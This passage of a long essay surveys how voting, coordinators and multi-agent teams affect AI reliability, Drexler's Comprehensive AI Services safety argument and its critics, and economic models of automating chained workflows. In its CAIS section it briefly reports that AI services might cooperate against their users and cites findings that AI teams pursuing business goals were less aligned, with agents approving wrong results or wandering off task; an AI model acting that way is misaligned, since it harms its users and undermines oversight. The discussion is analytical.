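GPT-5.2's results are hard to explain by the length of the puzzle. With voting, it solved the puzzle 96% of the time at *n* = 16, which takes 288 moves, but only 20% of the time at *n* = 13. Random errors would make the longer puzzle harder, so a more likely explanation is that some sizes contain a position the model reliably gets wrong. At sizes without such a position, voting can help a lot. At *n* = 16, it raised the success rate from 4% to 96%.

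LEAD deals with hard steps by having the model look ahead. It first collects several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model predict the next eight moves, with some sequences starting from the current position and some from the one before. It throws out any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

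Looking ahead can help because a wrong position may lead to trouble a few moves later, when the model can still revise it before finishing the answer. It also lets the model reach a hard position from an easier one. When GPT-5.2 got the first move of a sequence right, it usually got the rest right too, including moves it often got wrong when it had to start from them. On easy steps, looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate, so LEAD looks ahead only after a disagreement. Even so, Qwen3 did worse overall with LEAD than with simple voting at *n* = 14.

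LEAD also can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, because identical answers never trigger the longer look. At *n* = 13, it collects 13 answers before deciding. If the model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, all 13 answers will almost never agree on it, but if the model makes it 95% of the time, they will agree in about half of all attempts, and LEAD will accept the wrong position.

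Pushkin and Abbé present their results as a possible limitation of MAKER, but they compared LEAD with only part of MAKER, which voted without discarding suspicious answers. MAKER's program rejects a position with a missing disk, and a similar check for Checkers Jumping would reject a board with the wrong number of pieces. That check would catch the mistakes they describe, and the correct answers might then win the vote. So their experiment shows that voting alone can fail after fewer than 200 steps, but it is weaker evidence against voting combined with good checks. Someone still has to know what to check for, though, and counting the pieces is an easy check to add only after somebody has noticed that models get the number wrong.

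They also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, so a vote among several models might catch mistakes that a single model would repeat, much as von Neumann's shuffling brings together wires from different places.

### Which ordinary work meets the conditions

The two experiments suggest four conditions for this kind of reliability. Somebody must know how to divide the work into steps. The record passed between steps must contain everything the next step needs. At each step, the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one. Separate attempts at a step must also not tend to make the same mistakes, because voting would then fail to correct them.

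MAKER met the condition about dividing the work because the researchers supplied the strategy. They also tried a version in which models divided the problem themselves and voted on how to do it. This version multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. The result is encouraging, but people have known how to break up long multiplication for centuries, and models have presumably seen many explanations of it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important problems exist that nobody can feasibly divide into small enough steps.

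A complete record is easy to provide in a puzzle, where the position of the disks is all that matters. In ordinary work, something relevant often gets left out. Information theory has a precise version of this point, the *data-processing inequality*, which Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, applies to circuits with unreliable parts. If a component computes *Z* from *Y* alone, then

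$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *X* be what happened on the highway, *Y* the fields the form reader fills in, and *Z* the fraud score. The score can't reveal anything about the accident that the fields don't, so averaging a thousand fraud scores won't bring back the concrete dividers.

Payroll, adding up accounts and converting files from one format to another all have a known method and a complete record, but an ordinary program can already do most of these jobs without a language model or voting. Voting is more useful where nobody can write the rule for a step but the step still has a definite answer, such as reading a date in a message or the total on a crumpled invoice. Suppose the form reader correctly turns the driver's "yesterday" into 15 August nine times out of ten, and into 16 August otherwise. Accepting an answer only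 once it leads by three votes raises accuracy to 99.9%, and takes fewer than four readings per claim on average. An insurer would probably find that worthwhile even without needing a million perfect steps.

Translating mathematical proofs into a formal language is promising for a different reason. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so the workflow can reject a wrong step even if every vote is for it. But this check can't show whether the formal statement means the same as the original.

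The method is least suited to tasks that require judgement. Meyerson and colleagues could estimate their model's accuracy because they knew the right move at every step they sampled. An insurer has no such answers for cases like the phone claim. It could have experts decide a sample of cases, but then the vote would be only as good as the experts' agreement, and the sample might contain nothing like the next unusual case. If the component is right less than half the time on such cases, more votes will make the refusals look better supported but no fairer.

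Meyerson and colleagues hope that processes like MAKER could eventually handle problems on the scale of organisations and societies. They also expect these processes to be safer than increasingly intelligent models, because each component handles only a small part of the work and can do little harm with it. That seems plausible for deliberate harm. But a component that handles only one move can't detect that the strategy in its prompt is wrong. With an odd number of disks, the same strategy would take the whole pile to the second peg instead of the third, even if every vote were unanimous.

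## Coordinating the parts, and whether the coordinator must be intelligent

MAKER could use a simple loop of code as its coordinator because every step in the Towers of Hanoi is of the same kind. Most office work is less regular. An insurer's next step after reading a police report depends on the report's contents, so someone or something has to choose that step.

### What a coordinator does

Suppose the insurer in the car example adds a component that reads police reports. The driver's message dates the accident to 15 August, the police report dates it to the 14th, and the policy began on the 15th. The coordinator already divides the claim, routes the pieces to components and passes on results. Now it must also reconcile the two dates. It must also decide when to stop, because another enquiry may cost more than it could save.

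A script can do all of this if its designers foresaw the case. They might write a rule that the date in the police report always overrides the driver's. The script would then refuse this claim, even if the officer had written down the wrong day. Dividing and routing need little judgement when all requests have the same structure. Conflicts are harder to settle in advance, because the designers would have to think of every way results could disagree.

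In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how much some of these jobs contribute. They built a coordinating program for everyday requests, such as researching a topic on the web and turning the findings into a presentation. A language model splits the request into at most six subtasks and carries them out in order, while the program keeps a record of findings and files. At the end, the model checks the product against the original request and repairs any defects. The researchers switched off parts of this process and ran the same model, GLM-5.2, on 104 tasks.

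| Arrangement | Average score (0 to 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No dividing, no final check | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Dividing only | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

The final check alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement and added two minutes. Dividing the work took longer and helped no more than the check. The researchers let the model use the record of earlier work throughout, because without it the model lost track and could not finish the tasks. So passing on context seems to have mattered more than dividing the request.

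The choice of model mattered more than dividing or checking. With Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than GLM-5.2, the full system scored 0.624, well below GLM-5.2's score without dividing or checking.

### Scripts, central coordinators and peers

Designers have three main ways to organise several components. They can fix the order of the steps in a script. They can put one model, often called an *orchestrator*, in charge of dividing the work among other models and combining their answers. Or they can let the models exchange messages as peers until they agree or vote.

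These designs tend to fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such failures in teams of models estimating probabilities. In a fixed sequence, the later stages produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a team whose members criticised each other's answers, pressure to agree overrode a correct minority. A team that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint.

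A script can't be persuaded to abandon a correct result, and some designers use scripts for the jobs that models do unreliably. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed program keeps the record of an investigation, decides when to stop and does the checking, while the model only reasons about the evidence in front of it. *ToMAS* (2026) cites a simple fixed procedure for repairing software that did about as well as the best open-source agents of its time and cost less. It also cites evidence that taking the best of several separate attempts by one model often works as well as a team with the same budget.

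These results show that an unintelligent coordinator is often good enough. But the people who wrote the repair procedure had already worked out the steps, much as Prony's mathematicians did for the clerks. They knew that every request would be a software fault, and that a programmer would find the faulty code, change it and test the change.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Comparisons between teams and single models are often unfair, because the team gets more computing power or better instructions. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions, tools and budget the same. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a way of organising the work, and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5,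 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, later expanded), describes the five arrangements. In one, a single agent did all the work with one continuous memory. The others were a central coordinator with workers, a group of peers, a hybrid of these two, and a set of agents that never communicated. In the last, a program joined the agents' separate answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

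The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the team designs. For example, a central coordinator raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 81%.

| Work (benchmark) | Single agent | Central coordinator | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | −19% | +2% |
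| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −50% | −70% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | −1% | −11% |

Teams of peers did slightly better than a single agent on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, but the effect on some kinds of work was very large.

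Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read a company's official filings while another looks at news about regulation and a third examines the company's operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and searched less widely.

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent already did. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, and the part of it that concerns this effect is

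$$0.250P + 0.040A - 0.236PA.$$

*P* is the single agent's success rate, and *A* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both are measured in standard deviations above or below their averages. More agents raise the predicted result only if 0.040 − 0.236*P* is positive, which requires *P* to be below about 0.17, or a success rate below about 45%.

The statistical support for the formula is weaker than it looks. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and there were only six benchmarks. Once Kim and colleagues allow for this, the *PA* term, which represents teams helping less when *P* is high, is no longer statistically significant. The term 0.250*P* remains significant, but it means only that teams do well on work that a single agent also does well. A related term also remains significant, which suggests that wasteful teams lose more where single agents are strong.

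The threshold's predictions are better evidence. They were correct about the effect of teamwork in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software repair and command-line jobs, although each result comes from only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues treat the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design and don't claim that it holds everywhere.

Kim and Liu's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (2026), a Google Research post, describes an earlier version of the study with 180 configurations and four benchmarks. The gains in finance and the losses in Minecraft were almost the same as in the final study, but the formula explained 51% of the variation in results. In the final study, which has two more benchmarks, it explains 37%, so it would probably do even worse on unfamiliar work.

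The post also reports that agents without communication amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a central coordinator. According to the expanded preprint, these numbers estimate the additional work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Giving teams and single agents equal token budgets also understates how useful teams would be to some buyers. A single agent took about seven turns per task and a centrally coordinated team about 28, so a budget of 4,800 tokens per task leaves roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. An employer who wants the best result and can pay for more tokens might still prefer the team.

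Whether a single agent passes the threshold also depends on the difficulty of the work. Newer models would presumably pass 45% on most of these benchmarks, and a team would then add little. But people give better models harder jobs, and a single agent may again fail more than half the time on those.

### Why the Towers of Hanoi were different

Kim and colleagues attribute the bad results in Minecraft to the work being sequential. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a useful job. Messages between the agents used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

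But the Towers of Hanoi puzzle is just as sequential, and MAKER solved it without a mistake, so the need to work in sequence can't alone explain why the Minecraft teams failed.

A more likely explanation is where the designers divided the work. MAKER divided it between moves, so each call could start with a complete record, whereas the Minecraft teams divided it between roles. Each agent therefore had only part of the information and had to summarise it for the others, and a summary can leave out something another agent needs.

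The two experiments also differed in who planned the work and in their budgets. MAKER started with a winning strategy, whereas the Minecraft coordinator had to invent a division of labour for a job that didn't need one. MAKER's budget also allowed a vote on every move, while the Minecraft teams had to share a fixed budget. If a script sent a model the full inventory and recipe at every step and took a vote on each action, it would probably do much better than the teams.

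### Strong coordinators with weak workers

A coordinator that has to invent the plan needs some intelligence. Perhaps it could supply enough for the whole workflow, so that the workers could be simple and cheap. A weaker version of the claim would then hold, in which every part except the coordinator is unintelligent.

Kim and colleagues tested something close to this on web research by mixing strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies tested, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers succeeded more often (42%) than a team of only strong models (32%). With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixing made the centrally coordinated teams worse.

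This is one small experiment on one benchmark, and even the weak coordinators were general models that could read a request and write instructions. But the result makes sense, because a coordinator, like the person combining the page reports on the detective story, receives only its workers' reports.

### How teams of models fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 1,642 runs by seven systems in which several models work together. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The paper sorted the problems into 14 kinds, including agents ignoring instructions about the task (11.8% of the problems), approving wrong results (9.1%), wandering off the task (7.4%), failing to ask when something was unclear (6.8%) and stopping too early (6.2%). As an example of failing to ask, the coordinator in the car claim might request the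 value of "the car" when two cars had crashed, and the cost component might pick one without asking which.

Cemri and colleagues redesigned some of the teams without changing the model, and the results improved, so the models' abilities were not the only problem. However, the models were older, and newer ones probably make some of these mistakes less often.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates in which models exchanged answers for more than one round and got the question wrong. In 94.9% of them, the group failed to recover from a mistake. This figure is less informative than it sounds, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something.

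Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% also contained an error. Faulty reasoning was equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but models in the failed debates were far more likely to agree too early (71% against 20%) or to keep a mistaken view of the question (60% against 8%). Many of these problems began in the second round, when the models first saw each other's answers.

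Pitre and colleagues found that increasing a team from three to seven models did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did giving the models explicit roles or putting one in charge. Letting them search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The study used open models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best current models. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them had to share a job.

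### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

Microsoft's MAI-DxO seems at first to be strong evidence for coordination. It organises AI agents into a simulated medical panel that asks questions, orders tests and discusses possible diagnoses. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors who could use reference works correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%.

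Most of this lead came from the underlying model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with only a short instruction diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases correctly. The model alone accounts for about 43 of the 47 percentage points by which the system beat the doctors, and coordination accounts for about four. Coordination did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases.

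Coordination helped in other ways, reducing GPT-5's estimated cost from $8,400 to about $5,400 per difficult case and raising the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to nearly 69%. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that strong models gain less from being in a team. But even with the panel, Gemini 2.5 Flash was less accurate than GPT-5 alone.

The comparison with doctors is limited because all the cases were simulated and the doctors worked alone, although specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard.

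### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the most ambitious case for coordinated parts. Replying to people who expected advanced AI to arrive as a single agent with its own goals, Drexler proposed that it would instead arrive as *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS). A service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Translating a book, for example, may require enormous knowledge, but the service ends when the translation is finished.

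The word "comprehensive" includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. A routing service looks for an existing service that fits the request. If it finds none, development services collect examples, train and test a new system, and add it to the collection. Drexler argued that such a collection could eventually do everything a general agent could. Better services would also help build even better ones, so AI could improve quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

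Drexler's services are intelligent in the sense that matters for the insurance workflow. A translation service could be far better than any human translator, and it would have to detect when a literal translation doesn't suit a sentence. Drexler claimed only that no part needs the broad abilities and long-term goals of a general agent.

Drexler thought this arrangement safer for several reasons. A system whose task ends with a delivered result has little use for money or influence afterwards. Developers can limit what each service sees and remembers. They can also have services with different training check each other's work, which makes it harder for the services to cooperate against their users. For large decisions, some services would propose plans, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose. If a city wanted a new hospital, for example, the service checking for fire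 risks would have no stake in the design. He did not think this removed every danger, since people could still misuse the services or build a dangerous agent.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, had already made an economic argument against this kind of forecast in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, so in share trading it would lose to a system that acts by itself. Branwen added that agents learn better because they can choose which data to look at and which experiments to try. On this view, companies will build agents even if services would be safer.

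Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the report in 2019, found much of it plausible but thought that integrated agents might eventually overtake collections of services. Separate services can exchange only what their interfaces allow, such as the fields in the insurance form, whereas a system trained as a whole can learn what information to pass between its parts.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the chief executive's job as an example of work that is hard to train a system to do directly. Developers can train a narrow system to read scans because they have millions of scans with known diagnoses, but they can't train one to run a company that way, because each decision is different and the results take years. Ngo thought a system would more likely learn such work by first learning many other things and then applying them to the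 job.

Ngo's argument has held up best. Developers trained general models on an enormous range of text and then applied them to particular jobs, often with little additional training. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* accepts this criticism but keeps much of Drexler's original proposal, with services now built on general models.

Drexler's later defence, *The Open Agency Model* (2023), relies less on narrow components. A general model can still have a bounded role, proposing plans in one call and criticising them in another, with no memory shared between the calls, while people make the decisions. This preserves much of the safety argument, because that argument depended more on short tasks and separate checks than on narrow abilities.

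If the same model proposes and criticises, the critic may share the proposer's blind spots. Pitre and colleagues found that teams of copies of one model had more trouble recovering from mistakes than mixed teams did. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that teams pursuing business goals were more effective than single agents but less aligned. Dividing work among several models does not by itself make the result safer than giving all the work to one.

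### Drexler's forecast in December 2026

The most capable AI systems are now general models, which work alone or in teams. The evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

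A job that takes a skilled person 27 hours involves many decisions about what to do next, when to look something up and when to start again. In Drexler's account, a coordinating service or a person would make most of these decisions. Now a single general model can make them as it works, as Branwen and Shah expected.

The horizon is less impressive for work that must almost always be right. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If it completes 27-hour tasks half the time, it completes *t*-hour tasks with probability

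$$0.5^{t/27}.$$

It would then reach 90% on tasks of about four hours, but 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Dividing the work and checking each part before going on would still make sense for longer jobs that require 99%.

Drexler was right that people would mostly use AI for bounded jobs, such as repairing a program, that end when the user has the result. But the model that repairs the program can also draft a contract or plan a holiday, so the user no longer needs a routing service to find a different system for each request. Narrow systems have often become tools for general models. In the car claim, a general model could call the policy lookup, see that the recorded accident date is one day before the policy began, and ask the police whether the officer wrote down the right date.

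## When it pays a firm to automate a whole workflow

An insurer that could automate its car claims will do so only if machines cost less than people. Economists usually analyse this choice with the *task model*, in which a product requires many tasks and the firm gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it more cheaply. Suppose reading a claim costs $5 with a person and $1 with a machine, while settling a dispute with the driver costs $40 with a person and $200 with a machine, because the machine concedes too much. The insurer automates the reading and keeps a person for the disputes.

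The task model explains much of how American wages changed before modern AI. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compares 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When machines took over 10% of a group's tasks, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person by 8.2%. When new kinds of work gave a group 10% more tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Together these changes account for 67 to 84% of the differences in wage growth between the groups.

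But the usual version of the model leaves out the order of the tasks. Whether an insurer should automate the policy lookup may depend on who reads the driver's message before it and who decides the payment after it.

### One check for several steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer and colleagues build this order into the model. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also pass its result unchecked to another AI step. An *AI chain* is a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. For example, a data scientist might have AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and check only the report.

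If the check reveals a failure, she runs the whole chain again. The human time a chain takes, on average, is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

where *t* is the time she needs to instruct the AI and check its last output once, and each *q* is the probability that AI succeeds at a step. The bottom of the fraction is the product rule for reliability. A chain that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and so two checks.

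Suppose a workflow has three steps, AI succeeds at each 90% of the time, and a check takes ten minutes. Checking only the final output takes an average of 10/0.729, or about 14 minutes. Checking every step takes an average of 3 × 10/0.9, or about 33 minutes. The chain fails 27% of the time, but each failure adds only another ten-minute check, because the model includes no cost for the AI's work.

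A chain can also be too long. With 30 such steps, a single check at the end would take almost four hours on average, because the chain would succeed only about once in 24 attempts. Checking every step would take five and a half hours, while checking every ten steps would take 86 minutes. At 90% reliability it is best to check every nine or ten steps, and at 99% about every hundred, so more reliable AI needs far fewer checks.

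When the steps differ, the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially, but a firm can find the cheapest without comparing them all. Let *Cₖ* be the least human time that the first *k* steps can take, and *mₖ* the time step *k* takes by hand. Then

$$C_k = \min\left\{C_{k-1} + m_k,\ \ \min_{j<k}\left(C_j + \frac{t_k}{q_{j+1}\cdots q_k}\right)\right\}.$$

Either a person does step *k* by hand, or step *k* ends a chain that started just after some earlier step *j*. Working forward from the first step gives the best plan for the whole workflow. In practice, finding the success rates would probably be harder than doing this calculation.

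### Why AI may get a step that people do better

Under the task model, a firm would never give AI a step that a person does more cheaply, but a firm that can use chains sometimes should. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The table treats the example's units of time as minutes.

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI succeeds | AI with its own check, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
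| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI runs all three steps as a single chain, the work takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, on average. The chain fails about three times in four, mostly at the second step, but each failure adds only the four minutes it takes to check the final output.

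AI does the second step here because a person doing it would break the chain, and the first step would then take 25 minutes to either do or check. Chaining only the second and third steps would take 14.8 minutes instead of 10.4.

The saving therefore depends on a four-minute check at the end catching mistakes in a step that takes 25 minutes to check directly. That is plausible if a mistake makes the final result obviously wrong, as when a program fails to run. It is much less plausible for the car claim, because a handler who sees only a proposed payment of $17,500 can't tell that the form reader misread the date. Demirer and colleagues point out that their basic argument still holds if longer chains need longer checks, as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately. In this example, the final check could grow from four minutes to about nine before the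 chain lost its advantage over the step-by-step arrangement.

A firm can profit from a component that is wrong 70% of the time, as long as someone at the end of the workflow can recognise a good result. This supports the case for unintelligent components, but the person doing the final check has to supply much of the judgement they lack.

The order of the steps can also determine whether AI is worth using. Suppose a workflow has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes to do by hand or 6 to check, and AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. The hard steps are like the second step in the table. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, having AI do both takes 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the total falls to about 24.

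Demirer and colleagues call a workflow *fragmented* when the steps AI does well are scattered through it. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports an example from Peyman Shahidi, one of those colleagues, who compares lecturers with tutors. The two do similar things, but a lecturer prepares material in advance, which AI could do in one run, whereas a tutor goes back and forth with the student.

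### How a small improvement can remove a job

Over a longer period, a firm can also change who does what. In the model, a job's wage depends on all the skills it requires, so a broad job is expensive. Dividing the work avoids this expense, as Babbage pointed out, but each hand-off takes time.

An earlier version of the paper has an example with two steps. The first step requires a skill of 5 and takes an hour by hand, plus an hour to pass the result to someone else. The second requires a skill of 2 and takes four hours by hand, or one hour to check an AI attempt. Cost is skill multiplied by time, so having two people do the steps without AI costs 5 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 18. AI succeeds at the second step with probability *α*. The first step is as hard for AI as six such steps in a row, so AI succeeds at it with probability *α*⁶.

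| *α* | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Expert and assistant, no AI | 18 |
| 0.50 | Expert works by hand, assistant checks AI's second step | 14 |
| 0.75 | The same | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | Assistant alone checks a chain of both steps | 9.5 |
| 0.90 | The same | 4.2 |

Raising *α* from 0.50 to 0.75 saves 1.3, while raising it another 0.05, to 0.80, saves 3.1 and eliminates the expert's job. The firm switches arrangements at about 0.77, where both cost the same, so the expert can lose the job for a saving that is almost zero at first. Firms may also see little return on AI for years and then reorganise quickly.

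At *α* = 0.77, however, AI gets the expert's step right only about one time in five, and the assistant rejects five failed chains for every good one. The model assumes that an assistant with a skill of 2 can recognise failures in work that requires a skill of 5. If only the expert could recognise them, the job would survive well beyond *α* = 0.77.

Better AI can lead a firm to combine steps into one job as well as divide them more finely. If AI makes a difficult step easier, one person may be able to do that step and the next at a reasonable wage, and the firm avoids a hand-off. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that the outcome depends partly on the machine. A machine with standard inputs and outputs tends to split a job in two, while one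 that needs its user's knowledge of the case tends to make the job broader.

### Three tests on occupational data

Demirer and colleagues tested the chaining model on a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. Earlier researchers had labelled which tasks AI could speed up. Records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude showed which tasks people already used AI for, about 13% of the total. The database doesn't order the tasks, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a sensible sequence. The figures below come from the earlier version of the paper.

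The first prediction was that AI steps would occur next to each other. Runs of AI steps averaged 1.45 steps, longer than in almost all of 1,000 random reorderings. But a single step counts as a run, so an average this low means that most runs were single steps and long chains were rare.

The second was that fragmented occupations would use less AI than others with the same share of suitable tasks. The researchers measured fragmentation by counting each run of suitable tasks as one task, then dividing the new total by the original number of tasks. An increase of ten percentage points in this measure went with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 points in the share of tasks done with AI. The result was statistically significant only when suitable tasks included those where AI needs additional software.

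For the third test, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. AI was 12 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task immediately before or after. The difference fell to four or five points when they compared only tasks from the same detailed category. AI use two tasks away made almost no difference.

The generated sequences may be the most obvious weakness, but the researchers checked them fairly well. Ten alternative prompts gave sequences that agreed with the main one on about 80% of task pairs and produced similar results. The October 2026 version adds business processes whose order practitioners had documented, and AI steps cluster in those too.

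A more serious limitation is that the data don't show whether anyone skipped a check. Someone who uses Claude to analyse figures and then to write them up may read every answer in between. People may also use Claude for neighbouring tasks because it suits both, or because they already have it open. When the researchers looked only at tasks that people had mostly delegated to Claude, the effects were smaller and often not significant. The tests therefore support the claim that a task's position in a workflow matters, but they are only weak evidence that firms save money by not checking the intermediate steps.

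### When the quality of each task matters

In the chaining model, a step either succeeds or fails. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead assume that each task can be done better or worse, and that a product's value is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. An O-ring is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the name for production where one bad part ruins the rest.

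The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the newsletter aleximas, goes through the model step by step. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and each task's quality is *a* times the hours she spends on it. If machines take over *k* tasks and do them with quality *θ*, she can divide all her time among the rest. Her output changes from

$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n \quad \text{to} \quad \theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

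For example, a claims handler might spend eight hours on a difficult claim, two each on investigating it, checking the cover, valuing the loss and negotiating. With *a* = 1, each task has a quality of 2, and her output is 2⁴ = 16.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 1 | Output if machine quality is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 19 | 28.4 |
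| 2 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 5.1 |

Giving one of the handler's four tasks to a machine that does it only half as well still increases output, because she then does the other three better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism. An employer therefore can't decide about each task separately, since automating one changes the return from automating the next.

The example depends heavily on quality rising in proportion to time, but eight hours of negotiation are unlikely to be four times as good as two. If the handler's work stopped improving after three hours on a task, automating two tasks with the better machine would give an output of 20.3 instead of 36, and the firm would do better to automate just one. The focus mechanism is therefore more convincing for a complicated lawsuit, where extra hours can keep improving the work, than for a damaged car.

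### What the models predict for wages and jobs

The two models differ on what happens to the time AI saves. In the chaining model, the firm pays for fewer hours of work, and wages fall if the remaining steps require less skill. In the O-ring model, the worker spends the saved time on her remaining tasks, which makes her more valuable and can raise her pay.

Higher pay in a job does not guarantee that more people will be employed in it. Suppose AI doubles what each claims handler or lawyer can do and the price of the service halves. If demand is not very sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 41% more, and firms need 29% fewer workers. If demand is more sensitive, with an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much, and firms need 41% more workers.

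Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The job now consists mostly of solving problems and dealing with clients, so fewer people qualify for it, and those who do may earn more. If AI took over the hardest part instead, more people could do the job, and the pay might fall.

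The number of tasks in a job also affects whether automating it pays. An employer who automates one of a consultant's eight tasks still needs the consultant, but one who automates driving may no longer need the lorry driver. The aleximas essay concludes that firms will invest more in automating jobs with few tasks, because a firm saves the whole wage only when it automates the last task. A reader of the essay concluded that a job with many tasks may become steadily more valuable until machines can do all but one of them, and then disappear very quickly.

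In both models, therefore, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to whether people will lose that job. Gans and Goldfarb argue that forecasts based on this share overstate job losses when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. In the chaining model, the share can overstate or understate job losses. Tasks that AI could do may stay with people if they are scattered through the workflow, and AI may take over a task it does badly because it does the neighbouring tasks.

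### Programmers who doubled their output

Software development is a good place to test these models because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a program, that each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

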